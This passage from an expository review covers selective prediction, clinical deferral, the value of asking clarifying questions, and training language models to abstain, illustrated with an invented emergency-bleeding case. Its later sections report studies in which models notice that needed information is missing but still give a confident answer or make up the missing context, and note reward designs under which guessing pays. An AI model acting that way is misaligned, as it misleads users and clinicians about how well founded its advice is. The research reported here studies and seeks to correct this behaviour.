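Designers now use thresholds of this kind for language models too. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the task in the same terms, as meeting a limit on risk while answering as many queries as possible. (A later section covers how language models learn to abstain.)

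### Ambiguous cases, novel cases and omitted features

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for withholding an answer. Ambiguity rejection applies when similar past cases had different outcomes, or when the model is too crude to separate them. Novelty rejection applies when the case is unlike anything in the training data. A patient whose risk falls between 4% and 24% in the earlier table is ambiguous, while a patient with a pulse of 38 may be novel.

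A conformal program can signal both ambiguity, by leaving two possible outcomes, and novelty, by leaving none. Most ordinary classifiers can signal only ambiguity, so designers can add an out-of-distribution detector and refer a case if either check fails. If they also want to give the reason, they have to decide what to report when both checks fail, as with an unusual record that also lies close to the model's dividing line.

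The 34-year-old patient passes both checks. Her record is ordinary, as the previous section showed. In the invented example, the tool gives everyone with her record a 2.54% risk, so its confidence that she won't need treatment is 97.5%. With *d* = 0.1, an answer requires only 90% confidence. If the tool's inputs included her apixaban use and her true risk were 20%, its confidence would be 80% and it would withhold its answer.

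If each error counts as a loss of 1 and each referral as a loss of *d* = 0.1, sending all 1,000 patients home gives a total loss of 25.4. A tool with a field for blood thinners would refer the 30 patients who take them, for a loss of 3, and make about 19.4 errors on the rest, for a total of 22.4. The present tool lacks that field and can't get the same reduction by raising its threshold, because at a threshold of 98% it would refer all 1,000 patients.

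Hendrickx and colleagues mention missing features as one possible cause of ambiguity. A missing feature does sometimes show up as ambiguity, but only if it is common among patients with the same record. With these invented risks, the group's average confidence falls below 90% only if more than 44% of those patients take a blood thinner.

Her child affects the costs. Suppose a wrong discharge is twice as harmful when the patient is a sole carer, with a cost of 38 instead of 19, and the other costs stay the same. The highest acceptable risk for discharge then falls from 4% to 2%, and the tool should refer her because her risk is 2.54%. The general form of Chow's rule can therefore account for some moral omissions, but only if someone enters the right costs for each patient. A tool that applies one set of costs to everyone will send her home even if its prediction is accurate.

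### Evidence from breast screening

Breast screening suits selective prediction because most scans are normal and radiologists have too many to read. In decision referral, an AI system classifies only the scans it is confident about and leaves the others to radiologists. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues tested a cautious version of this approach in the German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

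The system used two thresholds on a suspicion score. It tagged the least suspicious 56.7% of examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, if the radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious, the system showed a warning and marked the place to look at again. It gave no opinion on the remaining 42% or so. Radiologists still read every scan, including those tagged as normal.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with AI support and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations in the AI group that the system had tagged as normal.

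Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the results if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have fallen by 15%, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because the count of 20 missed cancers includes only those that radiologists found. They may have looked less carefully at scans with a normal tag, spending a median of 16 seconds on them, compared with 30 seconds on scans with no tag or warning. In the control group, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans tagged as normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group, although the numbers are small and the two groups of women were not strictly comparable.

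The comparison between groups has a larger problem, because radiologists chose when to use the AI software. Some used it to read the scans tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the harder ones. The researchers changed their analysis plan to correct for this, and several further checks gave similar results. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the system.

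A randomised trial avoids this problem. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it (Gommers and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, 2026). Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant.

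Both studies support using AI to direct radiologists' attention, but they don't test how a system handles facts outside its inputs. The PRAIM system scored a woman's current scans and any earlier ones, so if she mentioned a new lump to the staff, only a person could take it into account.

### Learning when to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for the clinician's accuracy. If the tool is 80% likely to be right and the clinician 70%, referring the case makes a correct decision less likely. Methods that learn to defer estimate both, and hand over a case when the clinician's expected errors plus a penalty for using the clinician's time are less than the tool's expected errors. An early clinical example was CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023. It was trained on past cases that included the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. In a retrospective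 test on British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers while missing no more cancers.

This approach can help with omitted features because the clinicians' past results reflect facts that the tool never received. Suppose that a doctor asks each of the 1,000 patients about blood thinners and admits the 30 who take them. About six of those admissions prevent a wrong discharge, which saves 6 × 19 = 114 times the cost of an unnecessary admission. The other 24 are unnecessary, so the net saving is 90, or 0.09 per patient. Deferring the whole group is therefore worthwhile, despite the tool's 97.5% confidence, if the doctor's time per patient costs less than 0.09 of an unnecessary admission. A quick question about medication might cost that little, but a full second assessment probably wouldn't. Alur and colleagues relied on the same principle in the deferral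 rule, described earlier, that they tried on real bleeding patients.

More recent work also takes account of what people do with the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, gave online participants 25 hypothetical job applicants each and varied the algorithm that advised them. It could recommend hiring, recommend against it, or make no recommendation. The best version assumed that people would follow advice only when they were unsure. Participants who used it made better decisions than people without help and better ones than the best algorithm alone. (A later section covers how people handle deferred cases.)

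### Unequal effects on different groups

Withholding answers can raise a system's average accuracy while making it less accurate for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five image and text datasets. In each, models tended to rely on a misleading clue. For example, a model trained to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays can learn to detect chest tubes instead, because doctors often use them to treat the fluid. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

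The model often has high confidence when it makes these mistakes. Suppose it is right about 40 of 100 such patients and wrong about 60. Most of its right answers have low confidence, because the usual clue is missing, and most of its wrong ones have high confidence. If a confidence threshold removes 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, 10 right and 40 wrong remain, and accuracy falls from 40% to 20%.

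Jones and colleagues saw a decline like this in a model that judged hair colour from photographs. In a language task, withholding answers helped every group but widened the gap between them. When the model went from answering everything to answering half, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. The researchers compared each model with an imaginary one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse for the worst-off group.

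Training models to be about equally accurate for every group before any withholding worked better. Withholding then improved accuracy for all groups. But this method requires a record of each person's group during training, so it can't protect patients on blood thinners if no one has recorded which patients take them. Some conformal methods offer a separate error-rate guarantee for each category of patient, as Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues explain, but they also require a record of the category.

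Withholding an answer can also leave the person it concerns worse off. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers two loan applicants who are about equally creditworthy. One belongs to a group with little lending history in the data, so the model is less certain about that applicant and a loan officer decides without its help. The applicant may wait longer, and the result depends more on which officer takes the case. The researchers argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is the same for everyone.

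*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also addresses small subgroups, for which there is often too little data to make confident predictions. Its method bases predictions for them on the larger groups they belong to, and withholds a prediction only where the evidence rules out every fair one. That should reduce unnecessary referrals, but a small group may differ from the larger one in ways the data are too sparse to show.

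Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show every prediction and add a yellow warning to the uncertain ones, an approach they call selective friction. They consider this easier to defend in law than withholding predictions, because nobody loses access to a prediction, though it still carries some risk of discrimination. They are less sure that it improves decisions, since people often misread warnings about uncertainty or follow the prediction anyway.

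## Asking for the facts that could reverse the advice

A warning beside an uncertain prediction leaves the staff to work out what might be missing. A system that can hold a conversation, or prompt a nurse to ask a question, could try to find out. But there isn't time for fifty questions in an emergency department, so the system has to choose the ones whose answers could change the advice.

### The break-even likelihood ratio

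Let *p* be the predicted risk and *t* the risk at which the advice changes from discharge to admission. The sums are easiest in odds, the risk divided by one minus the risk. A new fact multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how common the fact is among patients who turn out to need treatment, divided by how common it is among those who don't. So the fact reverses the advice to discharge if

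likelihood ratio > [*t* / (1 − *t*)] / [*p* / (1 − *p*)].

In the invented example, the 34-year-old patient has *p* = 2.54% and *t* = 5%. Her odds of needing treatment are 0.0261 and the threshold odds are 0.0526, so the break-even likelihood ratio is about 2.0. Of the 1,000 patients with her record, about 25.4 need treatment, and 6 of those (23.6%) take a blood thinner. Of the 974.6 who don't need treatment, 24 (2.46%) take one. The likelihood ratio for taking a blood thinner is 23.6 / 2.46, or about 9.6, nearly five times the ratio needed to reverse the advice.

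If apixaban multiplies the odds of needing treatment by 1.43, the milder assumption taken earlier from the UK audit, the average risk is about 2.03% and the break-even ratio is 2.5. The drug's likelihood ratio is then only 1.4, so it wouldn't change the advice by itself.

A moral omission can reverse the advice by moving the threshold. In the previous section, a wrong discharge was a loss of 19 and an unnecessary admission was a loss of 1, so the threshold odds were 1/19. A fact that makes a wrong discharge *k* times as harmful lowers them to 1/(19*k*), so the advice reverses when the likelihood ratio times *k* exceeds the same break-even figure. If being a sole carer doubles the harm, *k* is 2, which by itself falls just short of the 2.02 needed in the original example.

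With the audit's figure, the break-even is 2.5, the apixaban contributes 1.4 and the child contributes 2. Neither reverses the advice alone, but their product is 2.8, so together they do. A system that checks facts one at a time would dismiss both. (If the patient would struggle to find overnight childcare, an unnecessary admission also costs more, and the product has to be divided by that factor.)

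### When a question is worth asking

*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* applies the principle to medicine, stating that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what doctors do. The underlying model comes from Pauker and Kassirer, who described the treatment threshold in 1975. As *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains, they later added two thresholds for cases where an imperfect test is available. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, even a positive result would not justify treatment, and if it is above the upper one, even a negative result would not rule out treatment.

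A question, like a test, is useful only if the answer could change the decision. With the invented figures, and ignoring any downside to asking, the blood thinner question can change the decision only for patients whose predicted risk is between about 0.55% and 6.3%. The 34-year-old's risk is well inside that range.

Whether to ask her also depends on the cost. A question is worth asking if

chance that the answer changes the advice × gain when it does > cost of asking.

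For the blood thinner question, the chance is 3% and the gain is 19 × 0.2 − 0.8 = 3.0. Multiplying them gives 0.09 of an unnecessary admission, the same as in the deferral example in the previous section. If such an admission takes ten hours of staff time, the hospital should ask whenever the question takes less than 54 minutes.

The same calculation ranks several questions. All the figures below are invented, and each fact is considered alone:

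| Question | Patients who say yes | Risk if yes | Likelihood ratio | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have a bleeding disorder? | 0.1% | 40% | 25.6 | 0.007 |
| Do you take a blood thinner? | 3% | 20% | 9.6 | 0.09 |
| Have you vomited blood more than once? | 50% | 4.5% | 1.8 | 0 |

The likelihood ratio shows which facts could reverse the advice, but not how common they are. The bleeding disorder is so rare that asking about it is worth much less than asking about blood thinners. The third question is worth nothing here because even a patient who says yes has a risk below 5%, which is too low to reverse the advice.

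Many question-asking systems instead choose the question expected to reduce uncertainty most, a measure called expected information gain. By that measure, the question about repeated vomiting scores slightly higher than the one about blood thinners (0.0088 nats against 0.0083), even though the answer about vomiting could not change what the doctor does.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built the better rule into a program for language models. The model lists the possible situations, such as diagnoses, and gives each a probability. It then proposes a few questions with fixed answers. For each answer, it re-estimates the probabilities and works out how good the best action would be. The program scores each question by averaging these values over the answers, then subtracting the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. If the best question scores above zero,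 the program asks it and repeats the process. Otherwise it acts. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty, the program matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives without needing any tuning.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, used a similar method to plan household tasks. Their assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake, the assistant often acted first and waited for the correction, which suits household chores much better than hospital discharges. The researchers also found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when given more reasoning effort, so a hospital can't assume that longer reasoning will help a model notice missing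 facts.

Both programs look only one question ahead, so they could miss a pair of facts like the apixaban and the child.

### Advice that a hidden fact could overturn

The break-even ratio depends only on *p* and *t*, so a tool can calculate it without knowing what its schema omits. For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.5%, the ratio is about 10.5, and few single facts are that strong. A hospital short of time could focus its questions on patients like the 34-year-old, whose ratio is 2.0.

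Statisticians apply similar reasoning to whole studies. They worry about unmeasured confounders, factors that affect both who receives a treatment and how well those people do. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, worked out how strong such factors must be to explain away an observed effect. The E-value, defined in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, puts this in one number. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

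E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For the audit's figure of 1.43, E is about 2.2. This treats an odds ratio as a risk ratio, which is reasonable if fewer than 15% of patients die. An unrecorded factor such as frailty could therefore account for the whole link between anticoagulants and death if it had a risk ratio of about 2.2 with each of them, beyond the factors the audit adjusted for. For the lower end of the confidence interval, 1.11, ratios of about 1.5 would be enough.

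Whether frailty explains the link between anticoagulants and higher risk matters more for deciding whether to stop the drug than for deciding whom to admit. If it does, patients on anticoagulants are still at higher risk on average, though the doctor would learn more by asking about frailty.

Confounding is a more serious problem for systems that learn which treatment to recommend from past records. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) assume a limit on the strength of hidden confounding and choose the policy that does best against current practice in the worst case within that limit. Allowing for hidden factors can greatly change the advice. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), a policy learned without allowing for hidden confounding never recommended Head Start, an American preschool programme. The more cautious policy, which allowed for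 hidden confounding, recommended Head Start for a clearly defined disadvantaged group and no intervention for most other children.

The AI can also withhold its recommendation. The method in *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) calculates a range for a treatment's effect on each person and defers to an expert if the range includes zero. When the researchers tested it on a dataset from which they had hidden information, the error rate fell as the system deferred more cases. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) gives a reason to send such cases to people, who may know a fact missing from the data.

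A bleeding tool could use a simple version of this rule. If its designers think a missing fact could plausibly have a likelihood ratio of 3, the 34-year-old's risk could be as high as 7.3%, so the tool would defer. For the patient with a predicted risk of 0.5%, the risk could rise to only 1.5%, so that patient would go home. The data can't show whether 3 is the right limit, because they don't include the missing fact.

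### ClarifyDelphi and questions about morality

An early system for choosing moral questions was ClarifyDelphi. It builds on Delphi, a language model that judges short descriptions of actions as bad, OK or good. Offering someone a cup of coffee is fine if they are a colleague, for example, but not if they are a toddler. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained a model to ask about differences like this:

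1. They showed 6,425 situations to five people each, who wrote the question they would ask a colleague who wanted advice. A model learned to write similar questions.
2. A second model learned to invent two answers to a question, one that supports the usual verdict on the situation and one that weakens it.
3. For each new question, the program added each invented answer to the situation and had Delphi judge both versions.
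4. The question-writing model earned a larger reward the further apart the two judgements were, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to earn more.

The reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If Delphi gives the three verdicts probabilities *P* after one answer and *Q* after the other, and *M* is the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*).

Suppose Delphi gives "bad" 90% and "OK" 10% for the toddler, and "good" 90% and "OK" 10% for the colleague. The question "Who did you offer it to?" then scores 0.9 out of 1, while "When did you offer it?" scores close to 0 if the time of day hardly affects the verdict.

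Human raters could think of both an answer that would support the verdict and one that would reverse it for about 44% of ClarifyDelphi's questions, compared with 37% for questions that just asked why. Another version wrote many questions and picked the one that divided Delphi's verdicts most. Its answers changed Delphi's verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi, but raters could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of its questions. So the questions that most often change a model's verdict aren't always the ones that people find decisive.

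The reward also ignores how probable each answer is. A question can earn the same reward whether its reversing answer applies to one person in a million or one in three, whereas the value-of-asking rule would score these two cases differently. The workers were mostly American, which limits whose moral concerns the questions reflect.

Kilov and colleagues found that four of their six models did better than lay people at naming further information that could matter, at least on published moral stories. (A later section covers such tests.)

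### MediQ and simulated patients

Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *MediQ*, tested whether clinical models look for missing facts. A simulated patient has a full medical record, but the model that plays the doctor starts with only the age, sex and main complaint. It works in five steps:

1. It writes an initial assessment, including what it doesn't know.
2. It decides whether it is confident enough to answer.
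3. If not, it writes one question.
4. It adds the simulated patient's reply to its notes and returns to step 2.
5. Once it is confident, it chooses an answer to a multiple-choice medical question.

The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of Llama 3, all old now. Giving them the option to ask questions lowered their accuracy by 11.3%, in relative terms, compared with answering from the same opening facts without asking anything. In most cases they asked no questions, and when they did, many of the questions were repetitive or had no answer in the record. For GPT-3.5, deleting the repeats and rewriting the conversation as an ordinary paragraph raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, which suggests that the conversation itself had made the model less accurate.

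The best version wrote out its reasons before rating its confidence, and averaged three such ratings. It closed about half the gap between the opening facts and the full record. (The next section covers ways of training models to hold back when information is missing.)

A newer system, *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026), ranks its questions. A model lists possible diagnoses and writes questions that could confirm or rule them out, plus one exploratory question. The system then asks the question with the highest expected information gain, treating closely related diseases as similar. When the researchers removed only the imaging results from a set of cases, unranked questions improved accuracy by about 1 percentage point and ranked ones by 23.7. When they removed every category of clinical information, MedClarify was 26.9 points more accurate than a model that asked nothing,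 but only 5.7 points more accurate than one that asked unranked questions. Presumably almost any question helps when nearly everything is missing. The bleeding patient's situation is closer to the first test, since her record lacks only a fact or two.

A useful answer can also make a model more willing to decide without making it more accurate. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three recent models 200 partial or complete records from 50 synthetic patients. Each model could diagnose, ask for one more fact, or hand the case to a clinician. At least two models chose different actions on 137 records. One model, Qwen, asked for more information on half of the complete records.

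Yang and Wu then compared the facts that Qwen chose with facts picked at random. Qwen made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after a fact it had chosen and 57.1% of the time after a random one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. But its diagnoses were right about equally often (64.8% and 66.7%). The risk for an advisory system is that having asked a question could make its advice look better founded than it is.

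### What members of the public leave out

Real patients are harder to question than simulated ones. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to decide what was wrong and what to do. Three language models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenarios directly. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, worse than people who used their usual methods, such as an internet search.

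Missing information was part of the reason. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only some of the facts needed. In nine of those, the person never mentioned any more symptoms. The models, which included GPT-4o, are old, but people's habits have probably changed less than models have. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real chat logs, describes users who ask for a diagnosis or treatment first and give relevant medical history only later.

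Bean and colleagues also repeated their experiment with language models playing the members of the public. The simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted the real users' results. This is a reason to be cautious about the gains reported in MediQ and MedClarify, which both used simulated patients.

People seem to like being asked clarifying questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with two versions of a Google model. One asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, and the other in 8%. Participants found the first more helpful and better tailored to them, though they had no clear preference about which to use in future. The study didn't measure whether the advice was more accurate.

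The placement of the questions made a big difference. In an earlier round, only one participant in ten directly answered the clarifying questions, because they were buried in long replies. One person thought they were rhetorical. The researchers later put the answer in a separate column, so the conversation contained only questions.

An AI that asks questions first may still not ask the right one. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) presents four cases that open with a vague message. In one, a person who is vomiting suspects food poisoning but has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which can be an emergency. Without special instructions, three recent models gave home-care advice before getting any answers in 9 of 12 runs. When the researchers told them to ask the most important questions first, they did this in none.

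However, the instruction didn't bring out the decisive fact. When a simulated patient revealed only what the model asked about, the diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and none of three with it. In another case, about a swollen calf, all six runs uncovered the recent long car journey that made a blood clot more likely. These are tiny numbers, but they suggest that a model can ask good questions about one complaint and miss an equally important question about another. Once the simulated patient revealed the skipped insulin, every model recognised the danger.

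### Including an open question

All these methods depend on the possibilities the system can generate. The value-of-asking rule needs a list of possible answers, ClarifyDelphi has to generate them, and MedClarify starts from possible diagnoses. A model that asks about blood thinners when someone vomits blood may never ask whether they have a three-year-old at home. So the system should also ask an open question, such as "What else matters here?"

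There is little direct evidence on whether asking open-ended questions helps. Dong and colleagues allowed only questions with fixed answers, to keep the calculation manageable. Sayres and colleagues counted open-ended questions, which appeared in about 8% of their model's first replies, but didn't test their effect separately. The best support is indirect. In the interviews described earlier, families explained a child's unexpected school results with facts that no survey had recorded.

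An open question also works only if the patient thinks of the right fact. She may see no connection between vomiting blood and a tablet she takes for an old leg clot, so the system should still ask about blood thinners directly. To find out about the child, it may help to tie the open question to the advice. "What would happen if you collapsed at home tonight?" would probably lead a sole carer to mention her child, even if nobody had thought to add dependants to the list.

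A program can't calculate the value of an open question in advance, since the most valuable answers are the ones it can't predict, but a hospital can estimate it afterwards. Suppose staff ask 300 patients who are about to go home, and the answers lead doctors to keep two of them in. If the gain is 3.0 for each of the two, as in the blood thinner example, asking the question is worth about as much per patient as avoiding 0.02 of an unnecessary admission, or 12 minutes of staff time at the earlier rate. If the same kind of answer keeps changing doctors' minds, the hospital can add a direct question about it.

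## Training language models to abstain when information is missing

An open question is useful only if the model stops to ask it. In the MediQ tests, the models usually went straight to an answer, and ordinary training encourages this. If a model earns a reward only for right answers, a wild guess is never worth less than "I don't know" and is sometimes worth more. Researchers have tried to change this by training models to abstain, which means declining to commit to an answer and saying why, for instance because a necessary fact is missing. (Models also refuse dangerous requests, but that is a separate problem.)

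### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. They sorted them into six kinds:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | An unsolved scientific problem |
| False premise | Whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds |
| Stale | A fact that has changed since the model's training |
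| Subjective | A moral dilemma with no generally accepted answer |
| Underspecified context | The dose for a dog at 5 mg per kg, without the dog's weight |
| Underspecified intent | "Who is the prime minister?", without a country |

The datasets also contain answerable questions, so the benchmark can show whether a model abstains too often as well as too rarely. The researchers made some of the questions with underspecified context by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. Doing the same to MediQ's medical questions removed the whole description of the patient.

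A second language model classifies each response as an abstention or not. Many kinds of response count as abstentions, including "I don't know", a request for clarification, and a balanced statement of several points of view. The classifications matched the researchers' own labels on 88% of a sample. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were appropriate.

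The researchers tested 20 models, mostly from 2024. Precision was close to 100% on most datasets, so the models rarely abstained without cause. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions that nobody can answer to nearly zero on MediQ. The models could recognise an unsolved problem but not a medical question with no patient in it. These are some of the averages:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
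|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 74% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 (Qwen 2.5 after reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 after reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |

Making Llama 3.1 fifty times larger raised abstention recall by only two percentage points. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out its reasoning at length before it answers, raised accuracy by three to five points but lowered recall by 20 to 28. Recall fell even on maths and science, the subjects this training concentrates on. The models often made up the missing context. Letting s1.1 write out more reasoning improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same on one dataset and got worse on another.

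Kirichenko and colleagues also followed a model called Tülu 3 through the usual stages that come after initial training on text. Imitating good answers and learning from people's preferences improved recall on most kinds of question. But on questions with underspecified context, recall fell below its starting level, dropping sharply during the imitation stage. The researchers suspect that few of the training examples lacked context. A final stage, which rewarded correct answers to checkable problems, reduced abstention again.

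These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the effect of reasoning training has also appeared in newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. Overall, the ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining.

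### Models that notice the gap and answer anyway

A model can fail to abstain because it doesn't notice that information is missing, or because it notices and answers anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these failures separately in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. One judging program checked the model's reasoning for signs that it had recognised a missing condition, and another checked whether the final answer was an abstention. Each program agreed with human labels about 96% of the time.

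The models that Gu and colleagues tested abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions. One of them, a Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, detected that information was missing in 52.9% of cases but abstained in only 21.1%. So in nearly a third of cases, it detected the missing information and still gave a definite answer.

One example is a geometry problem about the distances between three points, which doesn't specify how the points are chosen. The model that hadn't been trained to abstain assumed the usual textbook set-up and kept calculating. A clinical model could similarly treat missing information as a normal finding, for example by assuming that a patient takes no regular medicine because the note doesn't mention any.

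The researchers first tried plain reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each question several times and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Qwen3's abstention rate rose from 21.1% to 63.6%. Its detection rate after training is uncertain because the paper gives 77.8% in the text and 69.4% in the results tables. The lower figure fits the paper's other numbers. It would mean that the model detected that information was missing but answered anyway in about 6% of cases, rather than 14%.

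### Judge-Then-Solve

Gu and colleagues then tried to make the model decide whether a question is answerable before it starts on a solution. Their method is called Judge-Then-Solve. For example, one problem says that Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, eats two slices herself, and wants to know how many slices are left. The model has to:

1. List what the question provides and what it asks for.
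2. Check whether anything necessary is missing. Here it is the number of slices in the whole pizza.
3. Write "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE".
4. If the question is unanswerable, stop reasoning at once and tell the user what is missing. Otherwise, solve the problem.

The model first learned this format from 1,091 worked examples. It then went through reinforcement learning with a reward made of four terms:

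| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if the response follows the steps above, otherwise 0 |
| Consistency | 1 if the final response matches the written judgment, otherwise 0 |
| Task, when information is missing | 1 for abstaining, 0 for answering |
| Task, when the question is complete | 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, −1 for abstaining |
| Length | Between −0.1 and 0.1, for failed responses only |

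The task term counts only if the format and consistency are right. The length term favours shorter responses when the model has answered an incomplete question instead of abstaining, and longer ones when it has failed to solve a complete question. This is meant to discourage long speculation about missing facts without encouraging the model to rush complete questions.

Gu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3 and on a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. The questions came from the same collection as the training data, which was mainly mathematical, and from four parts of AbstentionBench, including history and MediQ.

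| Model | Training | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Noticed but answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek | Instructions only | 56.5% | 52.7% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek | Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 | None | 52.9% | 21.1% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3 | Instructions only | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0% |
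| Qwen3 | Plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3 | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 0.5% |

The last column is the difference between the two columns before it. This assumes that a model abstains only after noticing that information is missing, which was true of all 200 abstentions the researchers checked by hand.

Judge-Then-Solve almost eliminated the cases in which a model detected that information was missing but answered anyway. It improved detection much less consistently. Compared with plain reinforcement learning, it raised DeepSeek's detection rate by 24 points but Qwen3's by only 3.5. Qwen3 still failed to detect the missing information in 27% of cases, and a rule that makes a model act on what it has detected can't help with those.

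Instructions alone worked about as well as plain reinforcement learning. The researchers told the models to check first that they had all the necessary information, and to say what was missing if they didn't. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that instructions increased abstention without much loss of precision, though they doubt that instructions fix the underlying weakness. A hospital that can't retrain its model could get part of the benefit by changing the model's instructions.

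Both models answered every complete question before Judge-Then-Solve training, but afterward the DeepSeek model answered only 92.4% of them and Qwen3 94.7%. The paper measures accuracy among the answers given, and this fell too. Multiplying this accuracy by the share of questions answered gives the share of all complete questions answered correctly, which fell from 92% to about 80% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to about 88% for Qwen3. Gu and colleagues consider this a mild trade-off that high-risk settings would justify. They ran each version of the training only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

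### When abstaining pays under this reward

The task term implies a threshold for abstaining, much as Chow's rule does. Let *q* be the probability that necessary information is missing, and *c* the model's accuracy on complete questions. The format and consistency terms are the same for either choice, and the length term is small enough to ignore. The expected rewards are then:

- for abstaining, *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−1) = 2*q* − 1
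- for answering, *q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × *c* = (1 − *q*)*c*

Abstaining pays when 2*q* − 1 > (1 − *q*)*c*, which rearranges to

*q* > (1 + *c*) / (2 + *c*).

The threshold is 1.8 / 2.8 = 0.64 for a model that gets 80% of complete questions right. It ranges from 0.5 for a model that is always wrong to 0.67 for one that is always right. So the reward favours abstaining only if the model assigns a probability above 0.5 to something being missing.

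That threshold is far too high for the bleeding patient. In the invented example, 3% of patients with her record take a blood thinner. If blood thinner use is the only fact that could be missing, *q* is 0.03 and the reward favors sending her home without comment. The threshold is high because answering an incomplete question earns 0, the same as a wrong answer to a complete one.

Designers could subtract *k* points for answering when information is missing, which lowers the threshold to (1 + *c*) / (2 + *c* + *k*). With *c* at 0.8, a penalty of about 15 lowers it to 10%, and a penalty of about 57 lowers it to 3%. But a model trained with such large penalties would abstain on many ordinary cases. Rewarding it for asking a question would be better, because it can still answer afterwards, so a needless question delays the answer only slightly.

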